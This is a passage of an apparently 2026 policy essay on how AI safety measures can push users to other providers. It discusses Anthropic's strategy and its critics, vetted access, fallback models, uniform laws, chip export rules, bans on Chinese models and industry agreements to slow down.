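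There is some evidence of that influence. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the European Union's AI Act. In a pseudonymous LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But another strong competitor also speeds up the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely.

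CA23 still considers the strategy deeply flawed. As CA23 reads it, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. This plan requires a lead, and CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Amodei also sees leads of only a few months between American companies, and in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

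The right policy therefore depends on how much time alignment needs. If a few extra months of work would make powerful AI safe, a careful company with a small lead could make a great difference. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American lead could provide, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. But he also writes that a company can, to some extent, pull others toward better practices without being in the lead, which suggests that Anthropic could move more slowly and keep some of its influence.

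Critics also doubt the company's stated motives. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organizers' three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it weakened its pause commitment, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

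More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include people who want AI development to stop and others who want it to go as fast as possible, so they could hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement doesn't address where Anthropic's customers and researchers would go if the company stopped, so it leaves the replacement argument unanswered. The signers mainly object to trusting Anthropic to judge that argument in its own case. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, shares part of their concern. Fortune (2026) reported that he resigned in September because he thought both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

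The replacement argument is also too easy to make. OpenAI could justify continuing to compete by pointing to xAI, and xAI could point to DeepSeek. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could check this only if the company said in advance what evidence would change its mind. Anthropic came closer to doing that in its old pause commitment than in its new policy.

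### Vetted access and fallback

A provider that worries about losing users can restrict fewer of them. Under vetted access, it checks who people are and gives approved users abilities it withholds from the public. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use a Mythos model to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

Vetting is most useful when the same ability serves attackers and defenders. In the earlier example of 20 requests from security engineers, a restriction that drove all of them away raised harm by 12.5 units. Suppose vetting admits 16 of the 20 requests. Of the other four, three go to a model half as useful and one is never made. Losing these four raises harm by 2.5 units, and attackers are still shut out unless they pass the checks.

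Vetting tends to favor large, well-known organizations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model as much as a bank does, but have far less to show a reviewer. If she is not admitted, she can use an open-weight model or do without. A provider can admit more people like her, but each additional account is one that a criminal might steal or an insider might misuse. Vetted users can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. For example, the export-control order of June 2026 covered Mythos 5 even though only trusted partners had it.

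The advantage is also temporary, because open models catch up within months. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's later pause applies to the general release of new models, so the company may still have the option of giving them to a few partners.

Providers can also keep users by falling back to a weaker model. A student whose harmless biology question triggers a filter gets a slightly worse answer and has little reason to leave. Hua's data from the Fable 5 ban are mildly encouraging, because most of the labeled work moved to Opus 4.8. However, those developers had lost Fable 5 entirely, and people who lose it only for certain questions may behave differently.

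The weaker model could also help attackers. How much this matters depends on what they could use instead. If the fallback model is no better for an attack than GLM-5.2, an attacker who would otherwise have switched to GLM-5.2 gains nothing by staying, and the provider can watch what they do. If it is better, fallback gives attackers help they could not get elsewhere. Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the long programming tasks of SWE-Marathon, so it may well be better for some attacks, though it has safeguards of its own. A provider could choose the fallback model separately for each kind of danger, and choose a stronger one as open models improve.

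### Laws that bind every provider

When a law requires the same safeguard of every provider, users can't avoid it by switching providers. Lisk's estimates of where customers go after a price increase give a rough idea of how much this could help. If a rule made every closed product less appealing to the same degree, customers would gain nothing by switching among them. For every 3 units of use that moved from closed products to open models, about 13 would go outside the models in the data. The diversion share would then be roughly one-fifth, and the rule would reduce harm unless open models were more than about five times as harmful as closed ones.

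This is at best a guide to ordinary use. People who intend harm would probably switch more often than people who face a higher price, and some of the use that disappeared from Lisk's data may have moved to other models. A rule also has to be strict enough, because in Laufer and colleagues' model a weak one can make products less safe.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all set requirements for developers of frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework, which in some cases goes further than the law.

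The law can also require more than a company's own policy does. Fortune reported that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it made testing for disinformation voluntary. The newer document covers harmful manipulation, a closely related danger. If its rivals stop testing, a company can drop a voluntary test more easily than a legal duty.

Open-weight models are much harder to cover, because a law can make a developer test a model before publishing it but has little effect on the copies afterward. The developer may also be in another country, with no office for a regulator to inspect. Some laws also exempt smaller companies. California's act, as passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI estimates that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, took in $105 million that year.

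Governments could also require companies that host open models on their territory to filter requests. This requirement would not cover people who run a model themselves or use a foreign host.

Even a developer in a regulated market may remain far less careful than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute notes that the French company Mistral came last in its index although the EU leads in regulating AI safety. The ranking is weak evidence that the law has failed, because the institute stopped collecting information in June 2026 and the European Commission was not due to gain the power to fine such developers until August. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's reply that its models are open-weight, so its business customers can build in the controls they need. That is a fair answer for a bank that wants a safe product, but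 it does not address customers who want no controls.

Safety rules also need penalties to be effective. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and he compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks that ignore them. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 has the same weakness. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

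Amodei now wants Congress to make such evaluators compulsory and to limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. But a national law can weaken safety requirements if it replaces stricter state laws. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic "not clearly superior to passing nothing." Legislatures are also slow, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

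### Restrictions on chips and Chinese models

If a government can't regulate a foreign developer, it can try to slow the developer down. The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. BIS (2026), a Commerce Department bureau, says its rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

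The bureau gives national security as the reason for the rule and does not mention displaced users, but the rule could still affect where they end up. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would take longer to train their next models, so someone who left a restricted American model would find a weaker replacement. That would lower the harm ratio for misuse that requires a very capable model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

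The rule does not affect models that are already public. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it on any chips. Developers might also respond to a shortage by buying more Chinese chips, or by cutting work that does not improve their models' performance. Z.ai spent two extra weeks on GLM-5.3's safeguards in August, and it might be less willing to do so if it were falling behind.

The rule also burdens users in other countries. It adds license requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States. A Brazilian hosting company may therefore have to wait for a license that an American competitor in the same city does not need. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas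 data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule that it had not written.

Some American politicians have proposed restricting Chinese models. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. Such a ban would raise costs for firms that chose Chinese models to save money. A developer who had to replace GLM-5.2 with Claude Fable 5 would pay about eleven times as much per output token.

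If Chinese models were banned, many firms that use them would presumably look for a cheap replacement, such as Grok 4.5, which cost slightly less to run than GLM-5.2 in Taboga's comparison. But Grok's maker, xAI, scored below GLM's maker, Z.ai, on the Future of Life Institute's index, and the earlier Grok 4.1 had severe failures more often than any other model in Petrova and Burden's tests. A ban could therefore displace users to a less careful American provider. Other firms might switch to American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

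A ban would also have the least effect on the most dangerous users. Coinbase would obey it, but a law against downloading the model is unlikely to deter a criminal who is already planning a cyberattack. The stronger arguments for restricting Chinese models concern espionage and dependence on a rival state rather than displacement.

### Agreements to slow down together

If all the leading companies slowed down at once, their customers would have no faster provider to switch to. In his September 2026 plan, Amodei asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warned that some of this would be "legally challenging", because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. He asked the government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least allow them, with a narrow antitrust waiver.

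Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They say slower progress reduces the value of customers' subscriptions, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

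The suit turns users' demand for more capable models into a legal claim. But the plaintiffs are unlikely to represent all subscribers, since polls suggest that many people who use AI want it to develop more slowly. Public approval of an essay is also weak evidence of an agreement, and Amodei was asking for permission to coordinate, which suggests he thought the companies did not yet have it.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. If a court accepted their argument, companies could still slow down individually, but they could not agree to slow down together, which would be less likely to displace users. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid this problem without a waiver.

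Many critics of the defendants in the lawsuit also oppose an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose other rules for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An agreement among the leading companies could protect their position against newer ones. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance might let companies share test results and agree on security standards while each still sets its own prices and release dates. Altman has said that safety work does not have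 to wait for an exemption.

An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei's plan therefore ends with coordination between governments, including China's, though he expects compliance to be hard to verify. In September, the White House took a small step in this direction by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is broader but requires little. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the signers. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.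 The call gives customers no reason to leave because it does not require any provider to slow down. If it had required signers to delay new models, Google would have been an obvious alternative for their customers, since most of the AI users in Zou's survey already used Gemini.
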